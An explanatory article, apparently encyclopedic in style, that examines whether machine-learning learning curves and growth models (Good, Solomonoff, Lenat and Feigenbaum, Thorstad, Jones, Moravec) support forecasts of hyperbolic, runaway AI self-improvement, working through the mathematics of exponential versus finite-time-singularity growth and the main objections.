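# Hyperbolic growth claims in machine learning and whether learning curves support forecasts of runaway self-improvement

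## What is claimed, and what a learning curve is

Hyperbolic growth claims in machine learning are forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will improve at an ever faster rate, along a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The forecasts start from the fact that AI systems now help with research on better AI systems. If each new system speeds up the work on its successor, improvements should arrive at shorter and shorter intervals, and the process should eventually continue without the people who started it. The mathematician I. J. Good called this idea an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

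AI companies now discuss runaway self-improvement in their own publications. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers on what might follow human-level AI, describes a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, the research yields faster, more capable and more numerous systems, and those systems speed up research again. The report says growth could in principle become hyperbolic, but calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. Opinion outside the companies is divided. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports warnings from prominent AI researchers that the world is not ready for a rapid explosion, while *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) presents a sceptic's view.

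People on both sides tend to confuse three claims: that models improve predictably when developers put more resources into them, that progress is speeding up, and that progress will run away without human help. The third claim is much stronger than the other two. The phrase "learning curve" adds to the confusion because people use it for several different graphs.

### Training, loss and compute

A modern AI model is essentially a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. A training program runs an example through the formula, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with further examples an enormous number of times.

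Loss measures that error. When answers are either right or wrong, a common choice is to count each mistake as 1 and each correct answer as 0, so the average loss is the share of answers that are wrong. A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of a text, and its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the fragment that actually comes next.

Compute is the amount of calculation that all this takes, usually measured in arithmetic operations. It rises with the number of parameters and the quantity of training data, and it is a large part of the expense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. According to the same report, developers used to rely mainly on bigger models and bigger initial training runs, but since January 2025 they have got more of their gains from post-training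 (further training after the initial run) and from letting a finished model do more calculation when someone uses it. The "resources" in these arguments therefore cover more than the size of one training run.

Better software counts as well, since an efficient training method reaches the same result with fewer operations. Analysts therefore multiply physical compute by software efficiency and call the result effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from past trends. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten times a year. They warn that every factor is uncertain and that the true total could be significantly larger or smaller. Tenfold growth a year is very fast but still exponential, because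 the factor stays the same from year to year.

### Three curves with one name

In machine learning, a learning curve plots a system's performance against the resources used to train it. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, describe the classic version, which plots expected loss against the number of training examples. They trace the idea to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 reported how many repetitions a person needs to memorise lists of meaningless syllables. Ebbinghaus tested recall of the syllables the person had studied, while a machine-learning curve measures performance on new cases. Many practitioners also use the name for a plot of the loss during a single training run, which Viering and Loog prefer to call a training curve.

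Learning curves normally flatten. Mohr and van Rijn (2022) write in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* that researchers generally assume a curve converges to some limit, and they define the saturation point as where performance comes very close to that limit. They also describe a point after which multiplying the data by a fixed factor, such as two or ten, improves performance by less than some small amount. Viering and Loog found no single formula that fits all learning curves, and some systems get worse with more data over part of the range.

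The claim that models improve predictably with more resources is about this curve and about scaling laws, the formulas (usually power laws) that researchers fit to learning curves across models of many sizes. Neither axis of the curve shows dates, so anyone using it to make a forecast must also estimate how fast the resources will grow.

The experience curve, which comes from manufacturing, plots the cost of making one unit against the total number made so far. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Paul Wright described it for aircraft, where each doubling of total output cut the unit cost by about 20%. If the first aircraft costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. This graph doesn't show time either. If a factory takes ten years to double its total output, the next 20% reduction also takes ten years. Forecasts in which ever cheaper chips drive the growth of AI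 depend on a curve of this kind.

A capability trend plots the performance of the best available models against calendar time. Claims that progress is speeding up are about this trend, and runaway forecasts extend it into the future. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, shows the usual method. It fits eight kinds of line and curve, including a hyperbola, to four measures of capability and compares how well each predicted later results.

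The shape of a capability trend depends on the scale used to measure capability. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of self-improving AI, gives the example of chess programs. Their progress has been roughly linear on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same progress is exponential when plotted as the odds of beating a fixed opponent. It is unclear which description is better.

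Genewein and colleagues describe two ways that learning curves and capability trends could fit together. If each equal step in capability requires several times more effective compute than the step before, exponential growth in effective compute produces only linear progress. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows exponentially. Neither case is hyperbolic. Hyperbolic growth requires the growth rate itself to rise, and the proposed reason it would is that AI speeds up AI research.

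### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is exponential when the doubling time is constant, and superexponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth whose doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. The date at which the formula gives an infinite value is called its finite-time singularity.

The table compares two quantities that both start at 1 and initially grow at a rate of 10% a year. The exponential is e^(0.1t), where t is the time in years, and its growth rate stays at 10%. The hyperbola is 1/(1 − 0.1t), and its growth rate rises in proportion to its size.

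| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola | Hyperbola's yearly growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 11% |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 20% |
| 8 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 50% |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.00 | 100% |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |

The exponential doubles every time in just under seven years. The hyperbola doubles in five years, then in two and a half, then in one and a quarter, and so on, so its infinitely many doublings take ten years in total.

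In year 2 the two differ by about 2%, and Ord describes the available measurements of machine intelligence as rough and noisy. An analyst with real data is in a worse position than the table suggests, because she has to estimate the starting rate. Suppose she has the hyperbola's first five years and draws an exponential through the first and last points. Her exponential grows at a continuous rate of 13.9% a year and stays within about 6% of the hyperbola throughout those five years. By year 9, however, it has reached only 3.5, while the hyperbola has reached 10. Early data therefore barely distinguish the two curves, and most of the warning time has passed by the time later data do.

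Ord goes further and argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out without strong assumptions about the type of formula, because an explosion depends on how growth behaves over the whole course of the process.

More than one curve can fit the published data on AI progress. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves fitted its measures well, and could not settle on a precise growth rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has argued that capability, measured by the length of the tasks that models complete, has grown exponentially since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, had already passed. They use this plausible alternative to show how fragile the exponential forecasts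 are, and do not offer it as a rigorous forecast of their own.

### One word for two opposite shapes

"Hyperbolic" is itself ambiguous, because psychologists applied it to learning long before anyone applied it to runaway AI. Thurstone (1919), in *The Learning Curve Equation*, tried some forty equations on published learning curves and chose a hyperbola:

Y = LX/(X + R)

Y is the learner's performance, X is the amount of practice, L is the "limit of practice" and R is the amount of practice that takes a beginner halfway to the limit. Thurstone applied the equation to 51 typing students, with an extra term for the skill they had at the start, and predicted a limit of 216 words in four minutes. The fitted equation puts the average student at about 28 words at the start, 104 after typing 100 pages and 136 after 200, so the second 100 pages add less than half as much as the first.

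A hyperbola of this kind has two asymptotes, straight lines that it approaches but never reaches. Thurstone's curve approaches a horizontal one, so the typing speed never passes L, however long the student practises. The runaway curve in the table approaches a vertical one at year 10, so the size grows without limit as that year nears, and the formula has no values beyond it.

The two hyperbolas have nearly the same algebra. In Thurstone's equation, the distance still to go, L − Y, equals a fixed number divided by X + R. Practice makes the divisor larger, so the distance shrinks towards zero. The runaway hyperbola equals 10 divided by 10 − t, so it grows without limit as t approaches 10 and the divisor approaches zero. A good hyperbolic fit to a learning curve is therefore not evidence for hyperbolic growth in the forecasters' sense and is, if anything, evidence against it.

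Thurstone's typists gained less speed from each successive page they typed, right from the start. Yet over weeks of practice their speed at first rose at an increasing rate, because a faster typist gets through more practice in an hour, which creates a small feedback loop. Thurstone's algebra implied that this acceleration should end when speed reached a third of its limit. In the averaged data it ended at about 70 words in four minutes, close to a third of the 216-word limit. Progress can therefore accelerate over time even when each unit of practice yields less than the one before and performance has a limit.

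Forecasters who use hyperbolic formulas do not usually expect anything to become infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. These forecasters expect the formula to stop holding at some point before the singularity. Ord considers that acceptable because exponentials are good models of the early part of many processes that later level off, and a hyperbola might similarly describe a large range of capabilities better than any equally simple curve. Genewein and colleagues add that frictions typically bend such growth into an S-shape far before the singularity, but that nobody knows yet when they would set in for automated AI research. The two sides therefore disagree about how long the steep growth would last and how high it would go.

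### Self-improvement, autonomy and the chain of inferences

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. Ord uses the term broadly, whether people still do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, whether systems modify their own files or build an entirely new successor, and whether the gains grow explosively or soon taper off. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) defines it more narrowly as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. Recursive self-improvement is already happening under the broad definition but is still a prediction under the narrow one.

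The difference between them is autonomy, the ability to carry work through without human direction. Autonomy comes in degrees, from completing a single task to running a whole research programme. Scribner reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments "as directed by humans". Those systems have a high degree of autonomy within an experiment but much less over the wider research programme. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the "self" in "self-improvement" is. Where people choose the goals and judge the results, a fair answer is that a company is using its products to help improve them.

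Good could pass over this point. He began with a machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity, and reasoned that it "could design even better machines". A machine like that has no need of human colleagues by definition. Present-day forecasts begin with less capable systems, so they have to argue for each step on the way:

1. More resources produce better models. Learning curves and scaling laws bear directly on this step, and only on this one.
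2. Better models speed up AI research. A higher test score does not guarantee it, because research also involves choosing questions, waiting for experiments to finish and working out what the results mean.
3. The speed-up outpaces the rising difficulty of the research. If researchers find the easy improvements first, each further gain costs more work than the last, and the loop can lose pace even while the models get better. A failure at this step would not make progress slow. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would still pack a decade of human-only progress into each year.
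4. Human researchers become unnecessary. As long as some essential part of the work has to wait for a person, that person's pace sets a limit on the whole loop, however fast the other parts run.

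## The argument that learning machines will speed up their own progress

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, fitted the argument into two sentences. He called a machine that far surpasses people in all intellectual work "ultraintelligent", pointed out that designing machines is such work, and concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Written out in full, the reasoning has four steps:

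1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. That machine designs machines better than any person does.
3. It can design a machine better than itself.
4. Its successors can do the same, again and again, without the gains dying away.

Step 2 is true by definition for anyone who grants that machine design is intellectual work. Step 3 doesn't follow from it, because a machine could design better than anyone alive and still find nothing to improve in its own design. Step 4 requires a further assumption about the size of the improvements. Suppose the first machine builds one that is 10% better, which builds one 5% better, then 2.5%, with the gain halving each time. The improvements never stop, but no machine is more than about 21% better than the first.

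Good gave some support for step 1. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would produce ultraintelligence. He gave no calculation for this. The claim is very optimistic about returns to spending, since it means that twice the money would raise a machine from ordinary human ability to far beyond genius. He also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, a forecast the writer Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*.

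Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, which would learn from positive and negative reinforcement while an instructor taught it much as one teaches a child. In his argument, learning only brings this first machine up to its level, and the intelligence explosion comes afterwards, when the machine designs better machines.

### AI labour and the price of computing

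Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, turned the idea into a forecast in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He observed that the cost of computing was halving about every four years and credited this to computer scientists. If AI systems matched the whole human computer science community, the labour on the problem would double and the cost would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would then make it possible to run more artificial computer scientists, who would cut the cost faster still.

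In Ord's simplified version of the argument, the researchers are AIs running on computers, so doubling computer speed doubles their speed and halves the time they need for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third half a year, the fourth three months and the tenth about a day and a half. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years, as they fitted into ten years for the hyperbola tabulated earlier.

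Solomonoff's own equations have money in them as well as labour. He wrote c for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community counted as 1. He wrote x for the computing power that a dollar buys, and R for the rate of spending on artificial researchers:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community, c, grows at a rate equal to spending, R, multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys, x. In the second, the growth rate of x is proportional to c. The constant of proportionality, A, is about 0.173, the value at which the human community alone doubles x every four years. Each quantity raises the other, so c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive level of spending. R equals 1 if a year's spending at the starting price would buy artificial labour equal to the entire human community. Large differences in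 spending change the date only modestly. Solomonoff put it 4.62 years away when R is 1, 11.11 years away for a tenth of that spending and 21.51 years away for a hundredth.

To find a starting date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. He generously equated the computer science community with ten thousand brains, which would have cost 100 billion dollars. At the existing rate of progress, that price would fall a thousandfold in 40 years, to 100 million dollars in 2025. In the middle case, spending ten million dollars a year from then on leads to an infinity point around 2036. The forecast was conditional on software, and he thought that a general theory of problem solving, which he regarded as the critical bottleneck, might take from one to fifty years.

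Solomonoff did not expect an infinite result. He wrote that infinities of this kind usually mean the equations are breaking down, called infinity "a bit high", and forecast at least hundredfold growth in the scientific community over the 11 years. This is a small concession under his equations, because in the middle case c passes 10 about fourteen months before the infinity point and 100 about six weeks before it. By then the price of computing would have to be halving every two weeks. A forecast of hundredfold growth in 11 years therefore depends on the equations holding almost to the infinity point, through a final year in which computing becomes a hundred times cheaper.

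The weak premise is the second equation, in which labour alone determines how fast computing gets cheaper, and each halving of the cost takes no more labour than the last. Solomonoff saw part of the problem, which was that past progress had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He could see enough new ones coming for several more orders of magnitude. Of later ones, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

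### Knowledge that speeds up learning

In a third version of the argument, learning itself accelerates. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum worked on programs that store knowledge as explicit rules and concepts. Feigenbaum had helped create expert systems, which solve specialist problems with rules taken from human experts. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) drew on that experience in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* to argue that a program does a complex task well mainly because it knows a great deal about the subject. They called this the Knowledge Principle. Learning is also a task, so by the same principle a program that knows more should learn faster, which would in turn increase what it knows.

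Lenat had already seen such a loop stall twice. His program AM started with 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding interesting new ones. It made hundreds of discoveries that surprised him, then ran out of promising things to try. Lenat (1983) proposed a model of discovering both concepts and heuristics, and his next program, EURISKO, was supposed to find both. It could revise the rules that guided its own search, which makes it an early experiment in self-improvement. EURISKO ran for several thousand hours of processor time in half a dozen fields and became well known for winning tournaments of a war game with unconventional fleets. But it did badly at improving itself. Solomonoff reported in 1985 that Lenat had not got it to devise good heuristics for itself, though Lenat remained optimistic.

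Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected processor time to be the limit, but found that the limit was how little knowledge of the world the programs started with. They compared the programs to a campfire that dies because it is too small, and too far from the nearest trees, to start a major blaze. The analogy implies a threshold above which learning feeds itself instead of dying out. Cyc, which Lenat had started in 1984, was the attempt to cross that threshold.

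Lenat and Feigenbaum planned three stages over three decades. In the first, people would enter a broad base of common-sense knowledge by hand. Once the system knew enough to understand ordinary language, it would learn faster by reading. Reading can only supply what humanity already knows, so to go further the system would have to do its own research. Lenat and Feigenbaum drew a curve for each stage, plotting learning speed against the amount already known. The curve for hand-coding is roughly flat, and the curves for reading and discovery rise.

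They also estimated that the first stage would take fewer than a million frames (structured entries, each describing one concept), about 200 person-years, 50 million dollars and a decade. They thought a million frames would cover about all that people know, based on several rough estimates. For Cyc they multiplied 30,000 encyclopaedia articles by 30 frames each. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky had suggested that a person stores four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood, which comes to about 800,000 over the 200,000 hours they allowed for growing up. Reading would take perhaps another decade and would end with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. They called the evidence for the Knowledge Principle overwhelming, but claimed only a "moderate basis" for the three stages and "suggestive evidence" that the work could be finished within the twentieth century.

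Lenat worked on Cyc for about forty years, and the accelerating phase never came. The system grew far larger than AM or EURISKO, but people still had to supply its knowledge. This is strong evidence against the threshold Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted for a hand-built system. It is weaker evidence about learning in general, because machines did come to learn by reading, through a method the two had rejected. Language models acquire their knowledge by training on enormous quantities of text, without a hand-coded base. Lenat and Feigenbaum had listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the wishes of colleagues who wanted intelligence to be simple. Good's guess, made twenty years earlier, was better on that point.

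Cyc never reached the research frontier, so it could not test the last and most important curve, the one for learning by discovery. Lenat and Feigenbaum described such learning as constantly accelerating, but a few paragraphs later they wrote that only crossing the frontier would reveal whether the curve then slopes up or down. They also drew a curve of how well a program does a single task as its knowledge grows. It rises steeply until the program is competent, which in many fields takes between 50 and 1,000 rules, and then flattens because further rules cover ever rarer cases. If research behaves like one of those tasks, extra knowledge should eventually add less and less to the speed of discovery.

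### Thorstad's objections and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case against these arguments in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come to have about as much of it as people do. He disputes the strong hypothesis that machines will then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

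One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling regularly between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry did ever more research, whose productivity fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than in who works on it.

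The best reply is that, even if all of this is true, the outcome depends on how fast the difficulty rises. One commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a digest of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the research done by AI systems can grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Thorstad's chip figures illustrate this. Forty-three years at one doubling every two years is about 21 doublings, so if the work needed for a doubling rose eighteen-fold over that period, each doubling took about 14% more work than the last. In Ord's simplified loop, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before, instead of 50%. The infinite series of doublings would then take about 4.7 years instead of four.

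Rising difficulty stops the acceleration only if each doubling needs more than twice the work of the one before. Chips were far below that level, but they are no guide to AI software, so researchers have to measure its difficulty separately. The calculation also counts only research labour, and Thorstad's second objection concerns what it omits.

A process can't run faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories, capital equipment and large amounts of energy, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Lenat and Feigenbaum made a similar point earlier when arguing against relying on parallel computers. They wrote that a million people working on cancer would not find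 a cure in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months or years and its result determines which experiments are worth doing next.

Defenders can answer that some loops avoid the slowest parts, since a loop made only of software needs no new factory. Ord notes that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process takes decades, while improving a model's initial training takes months and rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds. But he says the very short loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and would probably run out of improvements quickly if everything else stayed the same. The objection is therefore strong against hyperbolic growth, which requires every essential part of the work to keep getting faster, but much weaker against a large one-off speed-up, such as the tenfold one in the nine-tenths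 example.

Thorstad's third objection is that resources and the laws of physics set limits. Packing more transistors into the same space has caused energy and heat problems, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He argues that any path to better AI will eventually meet similar obstacles.

Hardly anyone disputes that growth will eventually level off. The important question is how far above present systems the limit lies. If growth levelled off only after a millionfold improvement, a hyperbola might still describe nearly all of the rise, even if it applied for just a few years. Ord lists several possible sources of a limit. Training data may lack whole kinds of information, neural networks may be a limited method, silicon chips may be far from the best possible hardware, and even a perfect reasoner would have to run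 experiments. Some of these limits could lie close to present systems and others very far away.

The objection most closely related to learning curves is that huge gains in hardware have produced modest gains in performance. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose roughly linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad remarks that if intelligence rose in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and that anyone who believes this should explain what the number means. He adds that scaling laws also support the objection, because the power-law gains they describe are smaller than the proportional gains that some arguments for an intelligence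 explosion require.

Whether progress looks like a straight line depends partly on the scale, as it does with Elo ratings in chess. Ord shows that rewriting a measure as its logarithm can turn exponential progress into linear progress but can't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Slow returns to hardware therefore don't rule out runaway growth in principle, but they greatly reduce the gain from any finite amount of growth. On a logarithmic scale, for example, the 33-million-fold increase is only 25 doublings.

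The same commenter gives another answer, which measures labour instead of intelligence. If AI research keeps cutting the price of a year of a researcher's work, the total amount of research could grow hyperbolically whatever happens to intelligence. This reply is more convincing, and Solomonoff's equations already have this form, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Good's. A million copies of a competent researcher can do a great deal of work and may still miss what a better researcher would notice. Ord makes the same distinction when he calls models of this kind a "labour explosion" and writes that an actual intelligence explosion still needs modelling. Solomonoff expected the difference between more labour and more intelligence to be small, because the parts of one large machine would share their thoughts far more fully than human colleagues can.

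Thorstad's remaining objection is that sustained hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary claim and needs correspondingly strong evidence. The commenter replies that economic growth may have followed such a pattern over the very long run, in which case its continuation would not be extraordinary. Another participant doubts that the growth has to last, since a few days of it might be enough to leave people behind. The reply to this is that fast growth which soon stops may be impressive, as population growth was from 1800 to 2000, without being a break in history. A forecaster who defends a shorter and smaller explosion needs less evidence.

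### What argument can settle

Some of the premises can be established without experiment. If machine design is intellectual work, a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work also surpasses them at designing machines. An infinite series of doublings, each faster than the last, can take a finite total time. But a fixed delay in every round of improvement limits the number of rounds in a year.

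The other premises are about the world: that a machine can improve its own design many times over, that labour is what limits progress, that this labour grows faster than the difficulty, that knowledge speeds up discovery at the frontier, and that the ceiling is high. Philosophers have tried to support some of these premises without much data, and Thorstad's criticism of their attempts is the most valuable part of his paper. David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which would supply the step missing from Good's argument. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more intelligent than an average human, designed a computer, while an average human designs nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries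 were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with talent for design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to do what he did.

In Nick Bostrom's model, the rate at which intelligence improves equals design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If effort grows with the machine's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth is hyperbolic. In Bostrom's example of hyperbolic growth, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He defended the assumption of falling recalcitrance by supposing that capacity had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort.

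Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, because the research needed to double chip capacity rose eighteen-fold over 21 doublings. That correction alone changes little. Each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the one before, so the effort per unit still fell by a factor of more than 100,000. His case therefore rests on his other point, that intelligence has grown much more slowly than chip capacity. If a millionfold gain in capacity is a millionfold gain in intelligence, growth in Bostrom's model remains almost hyperbolic. If each of the roughly twenty doublings in that gain adds the same amount of intelligence, recalcitrance has risen and growth in his model is slower than exponential. Neither philosopher has a unit of intelligence that could settle the question. The output of AI research is easier to measure, which is one reason later forecasters have mostly followed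 Solomonoff in modelling the labour.

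## Growth models and the conditions for a singularity

Most recent models of self-improving AI build on one equation. In it, A is some measure of how good AI systems are, and dA/dt is the speed at which that measure rises:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here k is a positive constant, and the exponent p determines how strongly the quality of present systems affects the speed of further improvement. When A doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^p, so it doubles if p is 1, quadruples if p is 2, and increases by a factor of about 1.4 if p is ½.

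### The exponent and the date

Dividing both sides by A^p and integrating gives the solution for every p except 1:

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt

If p is below 1, A keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. A grows linearly when p is 0 and roughly as the square of time when p is ½. If p is 1, growth is exponential and A equals A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value.

If p is above 1, the last term is negative, so the right-hand side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at a finite date. The left-hand side must then be zero too, and since 1−p is negative, that requires A to be infinite. The date is:

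t* = 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1))

The quantity kA₀^(p−1) is the initial growth rate. If it is 10% a year, t* is 10/(p − 1) years. Every curve in the table starts at 1 with that growth rate.

| p | Formula for A | Year 5 | Year 10 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0.1t | 1.50 | 2.00 | none |
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 1.56 | 2.25 | none |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 1.65 | 2.72 | none |
| 1.1 | 1/(1 − 0.01t)^10 | 1.67 | 2.87 | year 100 |
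| 1.5 | 1/(1 − 0.05t)² | 1.78 | 4.00 | year 20 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 2.00 | infinite | year 10 |
| 3 | 1/√(1 − 0.2t) | infinite | | year 5 |

The row for p = 2 is the hyperbola from the first section. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) recalled his surprise that raising the exponent from 1 to 2 produced a singularity. He then found that any exponent above 1 produces one. As p falls toward 1, the date of the singularity moves further into the future but remains finite. The curves for 1 and 1.1 differ by less than 6% after ten years, although only the curve for 1.1 ever becomes infinite.

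The equation can give a latest possible date for the singularity even if real progress doesn't follow it exactly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that if the speed of improvement never falls below kA^p, with p above 1, the singularity occurs no later than t*.

### Jones's model and AI labour

The equation doesn't explain why p should have one value and not another. Recent forecasters mostly take their explanation from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 proposed a model of how researchers produce ideas:

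dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating or obstructing one another's work. If λ is ½, quadrupling the number of researchers working at once only doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β is greater than 0 and allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is ½ and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate of technology halves each time the level of technology quadruples.

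With a fixed number of researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributes the exponential growth of real economies to exponential growth in the number of researchers. If that number grows by n per cent a year, the growth rate of technology settles at λn/β per cent a year.

AI changes the result because software can now supply the labour. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and assume that the software does research as well as a person. A fixed stock of computing power, C, then supplies an amount of labour equal to C times A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many artificial researchers. Ord substitutes CA for L and gets:

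dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent p has risen from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ > β. A singularity is then possible even though ideas get harder to find and researchers get in one another's way.

Forecasters usually state this condition in terms of r, the returns to research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines r by the rule that doubling the inputs multiplies the output by 2^r. In Jones's equation, A^β rises in proportion to the accumulated total of L^λ. If L had been twice as large at every date, that total would be 2^λ times as large and A would be 2^(λ/β) times as large, apart from whatever A was at the start. So r equals λ/β, and:

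p = 1 + β(r − 1)

The condition r > 1 is therefore the same as p > 1. If λ is 1, Thorstad's figures for chips fit this formula with β at about 0.2. Then r is about 5, and p is 0.8 if the number of human researchers is fixed and 1.8 if labour grows in proportion to the technology.

Two forecasters can agree about r and disagree about the date of the singularity. Suppose both think that r is 2, but one thinks that λ is 1 and β is 0.5, while the other thinks that λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1. The first gets a p of 1.5 and, with the starting growth rate in the table, a singularity in 20 years. The second gets a p of 1.1 and, with the same starting rate, a singularity in 100 years. Whether growth accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. Estimates of r usually come from dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth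 rate of research inputs, which gives the ratio but not the difference.

Substituting CA for L also brings back the weakness of labour models, which assume that enough workers can replace a more talented one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Its model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them.

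The substitution also leaves out human researchers, so the result applies only once AI does all the research. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, modelled the transition. He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, V. Humans add knowledge at a constant pace, which he set at 1, and computers add it at a pace equal to V. The solution is:

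V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

The singularity occurs at t = 0, and earlier times are negative. Long before then, V is practically equal to e^t, an ordinary exponential. If computing power doubles every two years while humans do the research alone, the singularity is two years away when computers contribute as much as humans do, about seven years away when they contribute a tenth as much, and about 13 years away when they contribute a hundredth as much. At a hundredth, progress is only 1% faster than it would be without computers' contribution, which would be very hard to detect.

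Moravec considered his first assumption "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. If computing power instead rises in proportion to knowledge, his model produces exponential growth without a singularity. If it rises with the square of knowledge, the model again produces a singularity.

### The line between exponential growth and a singularity

Moravec wanted to know where between these two assumptions the singularity first appears. Ord gives a general test. Let the speed of improvement be any positive function of the present level, written f(A). At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the total time needed:

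t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, A reaches infinity at that date; otherwise, A keeps growing but never becomes infinite. When f(A) is kA^p and p is above 1, the integral gives the same date as before.

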